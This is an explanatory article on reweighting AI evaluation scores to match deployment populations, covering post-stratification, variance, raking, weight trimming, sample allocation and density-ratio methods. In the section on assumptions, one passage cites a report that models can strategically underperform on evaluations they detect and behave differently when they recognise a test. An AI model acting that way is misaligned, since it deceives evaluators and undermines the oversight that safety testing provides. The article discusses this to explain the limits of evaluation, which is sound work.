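# Reweighting AI evaluation scores to deployment populations, and keeping overall and subgroup scores consistent

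## What does it mean to reweight an evaluation score?

Evaluators run an AI model on a set of test cases, score each answer and usually report the average. Developers, customers and regulators read that average as a forecast of how well the model will serve its users. The forecast depends on the test cases resembling what users ask for, and they seldom do, because people build test sets from the questions they can collect and grade. Reweighting corrects for this mismatch by changing how much each kind of case counts, so that the average reflects the mix of requests the model is assumed to receive in deployment. The test cases and the model's answers stay the same.

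### The weights inside an unweighted average

Suppose a test has 600 coding tasks, 200 health questions and 200 casual conversations. A model scores 0.80 on the coding tasks, 0.60 on the health questions and 0.90 on the conversations, so its plain average over all 1,000 cases is 0.78. This average gives coding a weight of 60 percent because coding makes up 60 percent of the cases, even though nobody chose that weight. If the test had 200 coding tasks, 600 health questions and the same 200 conversations, the same category scores would average 0.70.

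A cell is one category of test cases that gets its own weight. This test has three, though a cell can be much narrower, such as health questions in Spanish. The weight of a cell is its share of the overall score; weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For K cells with weights w₁ to w_K and scores s₁ to s_K,

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

This formula gives the plain average when each weight equals the cell's share of the test set. Reweighting replaces those weights with weights from a target distribution, which is the mix of users, requests or tasks that the evaluator wants the score to represent. When the target is an assumed deployment population, the result is a deployment-weighted score.

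Suppose that 10 percent of the requests in deployment concern coding, 30 percent concern health and 60 percent are casual.

| Cell | Test cases | Score | Share of test | Share of deployment | Deployment share ÷ test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Health | 200 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Casual | 200 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |

The deployment-weighted score is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.80. Half of the total weight moved out of coding, but the score rose by only two points, and it rose because most of that weight went to the cell where the model scores highest. If all of that weight had gone to health, the score would have fallen to 0.68.

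We can also get this score by multiplying each case's result by the ratio in the last column of the table and then averaging over the 1,000 cases. A casual conversation then counts as three cases and a coding task as about a sixth of one, and the average is again 0.80. This method is called importance weighting because it weights each test case by how common cases like it are in deployment relative to the test set.

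Two correct averages of the same data can differ substantially because they weight the data differently. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives the example of a bridge that alternates between 2-metre and 8-metre spans. An engineer who counts each span equally gets an average length of 5 metres. A person walking across covers 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If long spans are the dangerous ones, the distance-weighted average is more relevant to deciding whether to cross.

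Published benchmarks have accidental weights like these. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) presents BenchHub, which merges 54 existing benchmarks and labels every question by subject and skill. Humanities and social science make up 25.5 percent of the questions in Chatbot Arena, a platform on which users compare models' answers, but more than half of those in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Evaluators use both to summarise general ability. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up 76.1 percent of MMLU's Korean counterpart, so a gap between a model's English and Korean results may come partly from the mix of subjects. The researchers also drew sets of 1,000 questions from BenchHub in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of existing benchmarks. Across 15 open-weight models, the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy under the four methods averaged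 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. Gaps that large can change the order of models with similar scores.

Some evaluators publish their weights. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives 0.40 to a set of school mathematics problems, 0.30 to the easier levels of a competition mathematics set, 0.20 to science questions and 0.10 to a test of truthfulness, and calls the result an illustrative summary. The weights are debatable, but a reader who has them and the cell scores can recompute the average with a different mix, which isn't possible from the average alone.

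### What has to be true for the weighted score to be an estimate

The arithmetic behind the 0.80 above is correct whatever happens after release, but using the result to estimate performance in deployment requires two assumptions. The first, stability within cells, is that the model scores the same on a cell's deployment cases as on its test cases. The second, overlap, is that every kind of case in the target distribution also appears in the test set.

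*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds both stability and overlap into its definition of a deployment-weighted score. Its deployment population has a new mix of case profiles but keeps the test population's distribution of outcomes within each profile. This is a strong form of stability, because an average score only requires each cell's mean to stay the same. For overlap, any profile absent from the test population must also be absent from the deployment population.

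Suppose stability fails in the example because the health cases in the test are tidy exam questions, while real users leave out symptoms and ask three things at once. The model scores 0.40 on real users' health questions, not the 0.60 it scores on the test. Its true score in deployment is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.74. The deployment-weighted score of 0.80 is too high by 0.06, which is the weight of the health cell (0.30) times the drop in its score (0.20).

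The raw score of 0.78 is too high by only 0.04, so reweighting has made the estimate worse. The wrong mix of cells had lowered the raw score by 0.02, and the easy health questions had raised it by 0.06. Reweighting removed the first error and left the second unchanged. The raw score was closer only because the two errors happened to partly cancel, which an evaluator cannot tell from the test data alone.

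This limit matters a good deal for safety evaluations. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) names three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test: enough cases to tell signal from noise, test inputs that represent the deployment distribution, and robustness that extends beyond the prompts in the test. Reweighting helps only with the second condition, and only by correcting the proportions of the cells. Kaur also points out that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model behaved differently whenever it recognised a test, stability would fail in every cell, and no choice of weights could correct the score.

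Overlap fails if the 200 casual conversations are removed from the test. The deployment weights still assign 60 percent of the score to casual use, but there is no casual score to multiply by 0.60. The coding and health cells contribute 0.26 between them, so the overall score could be anywhere from 0.26, if the model fails every casual conversation, to 0.86, if it handles them all. An evaluator might drop the empty cell and rescale the other two weights to 0.25 and 0.75. This gives 0.65, which is a fair score for the coding and health part of deployment but too low for deployment as a whole, where the model scores 0.80. The rescaling is easy to miss in a published figure because the weights again sum to 1.

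Whether a gap in the test data violates overlap or stability depends on how finely the evaluator divides the cells. Suppose a third of the health questions in deployment are in Spanish and the test has none. With a single health cell, overlap appears to hold, but if the model does worse in Spanish, stability fails and the test results can't reveal it. With separate cells for English and Spanish, the same missing data shows up as an empty Spanish cell. Finer cells generally make stability easier to believe and overlap harder to achieve. They also leave fewer cases in each cell, which increases the standard error of the overall score.

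The choice of categories can reverse a conclusion. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, recount how the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard compared the deaths of Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870 with the number expected if doctors had died at the same rates as other men of their age. There were 341 deaths among the doctors, against 301 expected from national rates, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and the doctors looked relatively healthy. Age alone was too coarse a classification because doctors lived disproportionately in towns, where death rates were higher. Westergaard advised dividing the material until further division no longer changes the result. This is good advice for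 evaluators too, as long as each group has enough cases.

### Where the method comes from

The technique Westergaard used was already almost forty years old. In December 1843 Edwin Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London that the average age at death be used to compare the health of different districts and classes. The actuary F. G. P. Neison replied at the society's next meeting, on 15 January 1844, that no two districts have the same distribution of ages, and that a district full of young families will have a low average age at death however healthy it is. He therefore recalculated the average for each district as if it had the same population as the metropolis. Keiding and Clayton start their account of direct standardisation with this calculation. Direct standardisation multiplies the death rate of each age group by that group's share of a standard population and adds up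 the products. The formula above does the same with cells instead of age groups and scores instead of death rates.

William Ogle made direct standardisation routine in the English Registrar-General's report of 1883, using the 1881 census as the standard. Statisticians then spent several sessions of the International Statistical Institute debating which age distribution should be the international standard. This was an early version of the question of whose requests an AI evaluation should represent. They also had a counterpart to stability within cells. Keiding and Clayton explain in modern terms that reading a standardised rate as the effect of an exposure requires assuming that, within each age group, the risk people would run if exposed does not depend on whether they actually were exposed.

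Survey statisticians use the same sum when chance and non-response have distorted a sample's composition and a census supplies the true one. *An Exact Small Sample Theory for Post-Stratification* (Doss, Hartley and Somayajulu, 1978) distinguishes this method, post-stratification, from ordinary stratified sampling. In stratified sampling, the surveyor knows each person's group beforehand and decides how many people to draw from each group. In post-stratification, the surveyor learns the groups only after drawing the sample, so the number of people in each group depends on chance and can be zero. The estimate is the sum of each group's mean times its known share of the population. *Post-Stratification* (Little, 1993) expresses this as a weight on each respondent, equal to the sample size times the group's population share, divided by the number of respondents in the group. For a health question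 in the example, the weight is 1,000 × 0.30 / 200 = 1.5, as in the table.

A census office often publishes totals for age and for region but not for each combination of the two. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan worked on this problem at the US Bureau of the Census around 1940, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Deming, W. Edwards*. They looked for a way to adjust a table of sample counts so that its row and column totals matched the population's. Raking does this by adjusting the weights to match one set of totals after another.

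Machine learning researchers took up the idea under the name covariate shift, where the inputs to a model change in frequency while the relation between input and correct output stays the same. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed how to weight observations when fitting a statistical model that only approximates the truth. In a large sample, the best weight for each observation is the density of its input in the population divided by its density in the data. The abstract explicitly links this weighting to sample surveys.

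Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied them to evaluation. They multiplied the error on each held-out case by the same ratio and proved that the weighted average is an almost unbiased estimate of the error on future inputs, for any model and any measure of error. Cases appear in the available data in proportion to their density there, and the weight divides by that density, which leaves an average over the future population. This works only if the relation between input and output does not change and the ratio is finite. These are the stability and overlap conditions again, applied to individual inputs instead of cells. In a simulated regression problem with 1,000 repetitions, the researchers chose a tuning parameter by the weighted score and by the ordinary one. The average error on the future inputs was 0.077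 with the weighted choice and 0.356 with the ordinary choice, compared with 0.069 for the best choice available. The simulation satisfied the assumptions by construction, so it shows how much the correction can gain when they hold, but not how often they hold.

### Subgroup consistency

Along with an overall score, evaluators usually publish scores for subgroups, which are sets of users or cases they want to examine separately. A subgroup may match one cell or cut across several. Spanish speakers, for example, send coding tasks, health questions and casual messages. Subgroup scores contain information that the overall score leaves out. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 29.5 percent of all model pairs rank in one order on science questions and the opposite order on questions about art and sports.

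Subgroup consistency means that a model that scores better in every reported subgroup does not score worse overall. Reweighted scores do not automatically have this property, though most readers will expect it. The best-known violation is Simpson's reversal, in which one model does better in every subgroup but worse in the pooled data. This matters in a safety or capability report because, without subgroup consistency, the same test results can support opposite choices between two models, depending on whether the reader looks at the subgroup scores or the overall score. If a developer or regulator ties approval to the overall score, the rule could favour the model that does worse for every group of users in the report.

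## How does post-stratification work, and what does it cost in precision?

An evaluator computes the post-stratified score by multiplying each cell's score by its target share and adding the results. It is harder to choose cells whose shares can be measured, and to keep the standard error tolerable when a minority of the cases gets most of the weight.

### From test results to a weighted score

The evaluator first chooses how to divide the test into cells, for example by subject. Reweighting by subject changes the overall score only if the model scores differently across subjects and the mix of subjects differs between the test and deployment. The evaluator also needs to know each cell's share of deployment, so the cells have to be categories that someone can recognise in a log of real requests.

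The same rule has to assign both the test cases and the deployment requests to cells. If annotators count a question about diet as health in the test set, but the software that sorts the deployment log counts it as casual, the health score and the health weight cover different sets of questions.

An evaluator who keeps the cell scores can reweight them when the target changes. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) corrects errors in the Enigmata benchmark, and the corrections slightly change how many tasks each family contains. To compare old results with new ones, the paper weights each family's recorded accuracy by its number of tasks in the corrected set. It calls the comparison approximate because the old models were not run on the corrected tasks.

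It is best to fix the target shares before looking at the scores. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) did so for 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. One set of weights counted all subjects equally, another weighted them by number of questions, and a third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The leading model scored 0.797, 0.796 and 0.776 under the three sets. The ranking did not change, since the runner-up was about ten points behind each time, but a developer who chose the weights after seeing the scores could have gained two points.

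With stratified sampling, the evaluator fixes the cell sizes before testing starts. *CoEval* (2026) describes a system that generates test questions to specification and guarantees every cell at least an equal share of the budget, rounded down. With 1,000 questions and 24 cells, each cell gets at least 41. Equal cells make it possible to measure performance on rare kinds of request, but they also give those kinds as much influence on the unweighted average as common ones, so the overall score still needs target weights.

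An evaluation can combine stratified sampling with post-stratification. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 models in conversation. They set up 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each. This gave small groups far more than their share of the data, so they used census figures to weight the results back to the two national populations. The age weights mattered most because a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics.

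### The standard error and the effective sample size

A cell's score is an average over n cases, so its variance is the variance of a single case, σ², divided by n. Multiplying the score by a weight w multiplies its variance by w². If the cases are independent, the variances of the cells add up:

variance of overall score = w₁²σ₁²/n₁ + w₂²σ₂²/n₂ + … + w_K²σ_K²/n_K

When each answer is either right or wrong, a cell with score s has σ² = s(1 − s). The calculation for the test with coding, health and casual cases is as follows.

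| Cell | Weight | Score | Cell variance | Cases | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 600 | 0.000003 |
| Health | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 200 | 0.000108 |
| Casual | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 200 | 0.000162 |

The contributions sum to a variance of 0.000273, and its square root is 0.0165, a standard error of 1.65 points. With the test's own shares of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 as weights, the same formula gives a variance of 0.000162 and a standard error of about 1.3 points. Reweighting therefore widens the 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.5 points on either side to about 3.2. The 600 coding cases now account for 1 percent of the variance, so adding more of them would barely reduce the standard error.

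The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a shortcut that needs only the weights on individual cases:

effective sample size = (sum of the case weights)² / (sum of the squared case weights)

In the three-category example, the case weights are 1/6 for coding, 1.5 for health and 3 for casual conversation.

- Sum of the weights: 600 × 1/6 + 200 × 1.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000
- Sum of the squares: 600 × 1/36 + 200 × 2.25 + 200 × 9 ≈ 2,267
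- Effective sample size: 1,000² / 2,267 ≈ 441

By Kish's measure, the 1,000 cases give about as much precision as 441 equally weighted ones. This shortcut is exact when every case has the same variance. In the example, the casual conversations carry the most weight and their scores vary least, so the real loss of precision is smaller. A random sample of deployment requests would need about 587 cases to match the standard error of 1.65 points. Kish's figure is most useful before anyone has run the test, because it can be calculated from the weights alone.

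Both calculations treat cases as independent, so the standard error is usually too small when cases are related, such as ten questions about the same passage. A comparison of two models on the same cases should use the variance, within each cell, of the difference between their results on each case. This is often smaller than the variance of either model's results, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions.

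Post-stratification can improve precision when the test set is a random sample from the target distribution. The weights are then all close to 1, and the method removes the error that comes from drawing too many cases of one kind by chance. Breidt and Opsomer (2008), in *Endogenous post-stratification in surveys*, show that the post-stratified mean is then more precise than the ordinary mean in large samples, unless all cells have the same average. They simulated 1,000 samples of 100 from a fixed population and divided each into four cells. For the variable that defined the cells, the ordinary mean had 4.36 times the mean squared error of the post-stratified mean. For a variable unrelated to the cells, the ratio was 0.92, so post-stratification made the estimate slightly worse. However, benchmarks are rarely random samples of deployment, and the precision lost to unequal weights can easily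 exceed this gain.

### Raking when only the totals are known

An evaluator may know how many deployment requests are in each language and how many are on each topic, but not how many fall in each combination, such as Spanish health questions. The evaluator can then use raking, which post-stratifies on language and topic in turn.

Suppose a test has 40 coding and 20 health cases in English, and 20 of each in Spanish. In deployment, half the requests are in each language, 30 percent concern coding and 70 percent concern health. The first step multiplies the English counts by 50/60 and the Spanish counts by 50/40, so that each language totals 50. Coding now totals 58.3 and health 41.7, so the second step multiplies the coding counts by 30/58.3 and the health counts by 70/41.7. The topic totals now match deployment, but the language totals no longer do, so a second round starts.

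| Step | English coding | English health | Spanish coding | Spanish health | English total | Coding total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test counts | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Round 1, languages | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50 | 58.3 |
| Round 1, topics | 17.1 | 28.0 | 12.9 | 42.0 | 45.1 | 30 |
| Round 2, languages | 19.0 | 31.0 | 11.7 | 38.3 | 50 | 30.7 |
| Round 2, topics | 18.6 | 31.3 | 11.4 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 30 |

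After two rounds, the English total is 0.1 away from its target, down from 4.9 after one. With further rounds, the counts settle at 18.6, 31.4, 11.4 and 38.6. Dividing these by the original counts gives the weight of each case, for example 38.6/20 = 1.93 for a Spanish health question.

Weighting on more variables only adds steps. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) weights a sample of job vacancies to known staff totals by department, grade and profession. Each step multiplies a vacancy's weight by the target share of its category and divides by the category's current weighted share. The software package that *balance* (2023) describes repeats these steps until it reaches a set number of rounds, the totals are close enough to their targets, or the weights barely change.

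*Auxiliary information* (2018) cites a proof that raking converges to a single answer. Among all tables with the required totals, raking finds the one closest to the sample's table, as measured by relative entropy. The answer therefore depends on both the sample and the totals.

Raking preserves the sample's odds ratio. In the test, an English case is twice as likely to concern coding as health, while a Spanish case is equally likely to concern either, so the odds ratio is (40 × 20) / (20 × 20) = 2. After the first round it is (17.1 × 42.0) / (28.0 × 12.9), which is still 2 apart from rounding. Each step multiplies a whole row or column by one number, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator and so cancels. *An Odds Ratio Based Inference Engine* (2013) uses the algorithm for this property, and *Iterative Scaling in Curved Exponential Families* (2013) extends it to more general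 tables and odds ratios.

Raking therefore assumes that the test set's association between language and topic also holds in deployment. That association may only reflect which datasets someone had translated. If language and topic were unrelated in deployment, 35 percent of requests would be Spanish health questions, rather than the 38.6 percent that raking gives. The totals alone would allow any share from 20 to 50 percent. Suppose a model scores 0.50 on Spanish health questions and 0.90 on everything else. Its overall score is 0.75 with the raked weights, but the totals allow any score from 0.70 to 0.82. They constrain the scores of individual subgroups even less.

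Raking cannot supply a combination that is missing from the test set, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. One advantage of raking over full post-stratification, according to *balance*, is that matching only the totals avoids fitting the weights to very small cells. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that raking can still produce extreme weights and does not give consistent estimates if the chosen variables do not explain who ended up in the sample.

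### Errors in the assignment of cells

According to Breidt and Opsomer, the standard assumptions of post-stratification are that every observation is in its correct cell and that the population count of every cell is known. Neither assumption holds when someone evaluating an AI system uses a classifier to sort millions of requests into cells.

Suppose the classifier labels one in ten health questions as casual conversation. The estimated deployment shares are then 10, 27 and 63 percent, when the true shares are 10, 30 and 60. If people sorted the test cases correctly by hand, the weighted score is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.27 × 0.60 + 0.63 × 0.90 = 0.809, which is 0.9 percentage points too high. The error equals the misplaced weight (0.03) times the difference between the two cells' scores (0.30), so it would be small if the two cells had similar scores.

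Running the same classifier on the test set doesn't remove the error in this case. It moves 20 health questions into the casual cell, whose score drops from 0.90 to 0.873, and the weighted score becomes 0.792, 0.8 points too low. Health questions make up 9 percent of the casual cell in the test set but 5 percent in deployment, so the cell's mix of cases differs between the two and stability within cells fails.

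Sorting the test and the deployment log by the same rule is still the better default. If both had the same true mix and the classifier made the same errors on each, it would report the same shares for both and the score would not change. Sorting one by hand and the other by classifier would shift the weights even then. If the test labels are reliable, the evaluator can also check a sample of the log by hand and correct the shares. In this example, if the check found that the classifier missed one in ten health questions, the evaluator could divide 0.27 by 0.9 to recover the true share of 0.30.

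### Trimming weights and merging cells

When a common kind of request is rare in the test, a few cases can largely determine the overall score. Suppose the test has 700 coding cases, 280 health questions and only 20 casual conversations, with the same cell scores and deployment shares as before. Each conversation then has a weight of 30, and the standard error of the overall score is 4.1 points.

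Trimming caps the weights and rescales them. This usually lowers the variance, but it also biases the average, because the weights no longer match the target distribution. The last column below shows the combined error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

| Maximum weight | Casual share after trimming | Expected score | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) |
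|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.800 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 56% | 0.789 | −1.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.733 | −6.7 | 2.7 | 7.2 |

A light trim helps slightly. The severe trim has the smallest standard error but by far the largest total error, so a reader who saw only the standard error would prefer it. In practice, the evaluator can't compute the bias exactly, because it depends on the score of the cell with too few cases. Trimming in effect changes the target distribution, so a report should give the resulting shares. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) builds limits on the weights into the calculation that finds them, so they don't need adjusting afterwards.

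Trimming can increase the variance. In the original test with 200 casual conversations, lowering their weight from 3 to 2 raises Kish's effective sample size from 441 to 505. But the true standard error also rises, from 1.65 to 1.69 points, because some of the weight moves to health questions, where the results vary more.

Merging cells similarly reduces the standard error but can add bias. Suppose the 200 health questions include 10 in Spanish, while a third of deployment's health questions are in Spanish. With a separate Spanish cell, those 10 questions determine 10 percent of the overall score, and the standard error is about 2.1 points. Merging the two languages brings it back to 1.65 but gives the Spanish questions too little weight. The bias is the weight of the merged cell (0.30), times the gap between the Spanish share in deployment and in the test (0.33 − 0.05), times the difference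 in score between the languages. Merging gives the smaller total error only if that difference is below about 16 points.

Very small cells also make the standard error unreliable. If a model answers all 10 Spanish questions correctly, the cell's estimated variance is zero, and a cell with one case has no variance estimate at all. In Breidt and Opsomer's simulations with six cells and samples of 50, about 55 of every 1,000 samples had a cell with fewer than two cases, and the researchers left those samples out of their summary. Instead of merging cells, evaluators can use regression or shrinkage, which use information from other cells.

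### Spending a labelling budget

An evaluator who has not yet graded the cases can avoid much of this loss of precision by choosing how many to grade in each cell. Under proportional allocation, the number graded in each cell is proportional to its target share. With 1,000 labels in the three-category example, the evaluator grades 100 coding tasks, 300 health questions and 600 conversations, and the standard error falls from 1.65 to 1.19 points.

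Neyman allocation also accounts for how much results vary within each cell. It makes the number of cases proportional to wσ, the cell's weight times its standard deviation, which minimises the estimate's variance for a fixed number of labels. The products are 0.040, 0.147 and 0.180, so the allocation is 109, 400 and 491 cases, and the standard error is 1.16 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from matching the target shares.

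Neyman allocation requires the evaluator to estimate the standard deviations before seeing the results. If the evaluator guesses that the model handles 99 percent of casual conversations correctly when the truth is 90 percent, the rule assigns only 242 labels to the casual cell. The standard error is then 1.34 points, which is higher than under proportional allocation.

This also happens with real models. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on 34 image-classification tasks. They used the model's confidence in each answer to predict whether it was right, and grouped images with similar predictions into ten cells. They then estimated accuracy using the true labels for a small sample, and compared the estimate with the accuracy on the full set.

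Fogliato and colleagues found that, with cells based on CLIP's own confidence, the mean squared error under proportional allocation was 0.57 to 1.02 times that of a simple random sample. Under Neyman allocation the range was 0.43 to 1.38, and the error was higher than with random sampling on 14 tasks. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs of everyday objects, Neyman allocation assigned too few labels to the images on which CLIP was most confident, even though its results on those images varied considerably. Predictions from a larger CLIP model, calibrated so that confidence matched observed accuracy, worked much better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they reduced the error to 0.38 times the random-sampling figure with proportional allocation and 0.20 times with Neyman allocation. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default and Neyman allocation only where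 the predictions are well calibrated.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, reach a similar conclusion for language models. They had automatic scores for every response and wanted to use as few human judgments as possible. Once they had divided the responses into ten cells by automatic score and sampled each cell proportionally, the best fixed correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00 to 5.27 percent in the main tests. Unequal allocation sometimes gained more, but it did worse when the automatic scores were confident and the human scores disagreed with one another. They also tried learning the allocation from a first batch of human labels. On a question-answering dataset, a cautious version of this method beat an allocation based on automatic scores alone for 17 of 19 systems. However, the usual 95 percent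 intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time, because the first batch of labels influenced both the sampling and the estimate.

Both studies estimate performance on the pool they sampled from. To estimate performance in a different deployment population, an evaluator would have to set the allocation by the deployment shares, as in the three-category example.

### Can model scores define the cells?

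Fogliato's and Liu's teams built cells from predictions made before anyone had graded the sampled cases. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) instead built them from the models' actual scores. They wanted to know whether a model's accuracy depends on how the user writes. They combined 100 short character descriptions with 12 attributes, such as age or education, to get 1,200 personas, and had a language model rewrite benchmark questions in the style of each. Ten models answered the rewritten questions, which came from benchmarks of reading comprehension (CoQA), common sense (CosmosQA) and data-science code (DS-1000).

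The rewriting model refused 21 percent of the CosmosQA prompts and 10 percent of the DS-1000 prompts, and a second check removed rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. If these steps remove hard questions more often than easy ones, every model's average score rises. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on the easy half of the questions and 0.30 on the hard half. If 90 percent of the easy questions and 60 percent of the hard ones remain, its average rises from 0.60 to 0.66 even though style has had no effect.

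To correct this, Truong and colleagues averaged the ten models' scores on each original question and used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the questions into ten levels of difficulty. They then computed scores on the rewritten questions at each level and weighted each level by its share of the original benchmark. In the example above, this would return the average to 0.60.

Writing style still affected accuracy after the correction. Between the best and worst quarters of personas, Qwen-3-32b's accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.73 on CosmosQA and from 0.18 to 0.12 on DS-1000. The paper reports average gaps across models of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points for the three benchmarks, but its chart labels these as relative changes, which fits the Qwen figures better. In a simulation based on the public DS-1000 leaderboard, models fell by as many as 19 places or rose by as many as 14, depending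 on which personas supplied the questions. The researchers stress that the personas do not represent real groups of users, and they weighted each persona by how many of its rewrites survived, so the average over personas does not describe any deployment population.

Building cells from scores raises a concern about circularity, because the scores are also what the evaluation measures. Breidt and Opsomer studied a related case in forestry, where the cells come from a map produced by a model fitted to the survey's own field plots. They proved that, for a standard class of regression models and boundaries fixed in advance, the estimate has the same large-sample variance as if the cells had been fixed beforehand. In their simulations with samples of 50 and 100, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value between 92.1 and 95.8 percent of the time.

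This proof doesn't cover clusters formed directly from outcomes, but the persona study has a different justification. Every original question has a score, including those that later dropped out, so the researchers know each level's exact share. Each rewritten question belongs to the same level as its original. Cells based on scores for the rewritten questions would not be legitimate, because the questions that dropped out have no such scores, so the size of each cell would be unknown.

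The correction still assumes that the questions that dropped out would have scored like surviving questions of the same difficulty. This could fail if long or technical questions are both harder to rewrite and more sensitive to style. The difficulty levels are also somewhat noisy, because the models' answers involve chance and a lucky run can make a hard question look easy. This noise leaves part of the bias in place.

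An evaluator can use cells of this kind to restore the mix of an existing benchmark, but not to match the benchmark to deployment. User requests have no answer key or scores from ten models, so the evaluator would have to predict their difficulty from the text, which would introduce the classification errors described above.

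## What can be done when categories are too small or deployment data are unlabelled?

An evaluator who crosses ten languages with twelve topics and five user groups gets 600 cells. A test of 1,000 cases then has fewer than two cases per cell on average, and many cells have none. Surveys have the same problem, and *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) uses one of 2,002 people in which most cells are empty or sparse. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which non-Hispanic African American men between 39 and 52 would make up about 1.3 percent of a representative US sample of a few thousand people. That is a few dozen men at most, too few to show how well a model predicts their risk of heart disease.

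Logs of deployment requests rarely include category labels or grades, so the evaluator may not know each cell's share of requests. The evaluator may still be able to estimate weights from the text of the requests alone, and can use results from larger cells to help estimate the scores of small ones.

### Estimating weights with a classifier

An evaluator can estimate importance weights, known as density ratios, by training a classifier to tell test cases from deployment requests. This method doesn't require defining cells or grading the requests.

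Suppose there are n_test test cases and n_dep deployment requests, with densities p_test and p_dep. Let c(x) be the probability, according to the classifier, that case x came from deployment. If the classifier is accurate, Bayes' rule gives

c(x) = n_dep p_dep(x) / (n_dep p_dep(x) + n_test p_test(x))

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator, and rearranging gives the density ratio:

p_dep(x) / p_test(x) = (n_test / n_dep) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

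In the three-category example, 200 of the 1,000 test cases are health questions. If 30 percent of the log's 4,000 requests concern health, the log has 1,200 health questions. A classifier that uses only the category gives a health question a probability of 1,200/1,400 = 0.857 of coming from deployment, which is odds of 6. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of test cases to logged requests, 1,000/4,000, gives 1.5, the same weight as before. A classifier that uses the whole text gives each case its own weight.

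These ratios can become very large. Suppose the test set and the log have 1,000 cases each, and the classifier gives 995 test cases a probability of 1/3 and the other five a probability of 0.99. The ratios are 0.5 and 99, so five cases carry half of the total weight and the effective sample size is about 20. One more failure among those five lowers the score by 10 points. Small errors in the classifier can also change the ratios a lot. If it gave the five cases a probability of 0.995 instead of 0.99, their ratio would be 199 and they would carry two thirds of the weight.

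If a classifier can separate test cases from deployment cases very well, the two sets hardly overlap, which is a problem for the evaluator. The difference between them may not matter to the score. For example, test questions might end in a full stop while users' questions don't. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, simulated this by adding an irrelevant feature that every deployment case had and few test cases had. When the feature was rare enough in the test set, the classifier's weights produced a larger error than using no weights.

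### Weighting on features the evaluator chooses

Chen and colleagues' method, Mandoline, avoids this by estimating the density ratio from the answers to simple yes-or-no rules instead of from the full text. The evaluator writes these rules, called slicing functions. An example is "the text contains *not*".

The ratio is proportional to exp(δ₁g₁ + … + δ_k g_k), where g₁ to g_k are the answers to k rules, coded as 1 or −1. The formula can also include terms for pairs of related rules. Fitting the δ values makes each rule's weighted frequency in the test set match its frequency in deployment. If the rules are accurate, this amounts to raking on the rules. Mandoline adds a correction for inaccurate rules, based on error rates that the evaluator specifies. In their slides, Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with rules for negation, male pronouns and strong sentiment. Accuracy in that example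 is 91 percent on the test set, and the estimate for deployment is 84 percent.

Like any reweighting, the method needs stability, and the rules must capture every change in the mix of cases that affects the score. Chen and colleagues prove an error bound with one term for relevant changes that the rules miss and another that grows with the largest weight. Coarse rules keep the weights small but may miss relevant changes.

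They tested the method on older image and text classifiers. In one task, blurry photographs rose from 1 percent of the test set to 30 percent of the target set. In another, the share of online comments that mention particular identities changed. In the third, the data changed from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs from one genre, to MNLI, which covers several. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy in percentage points.

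| Task | No weights | Classifier weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry photographs (ResNet-50) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

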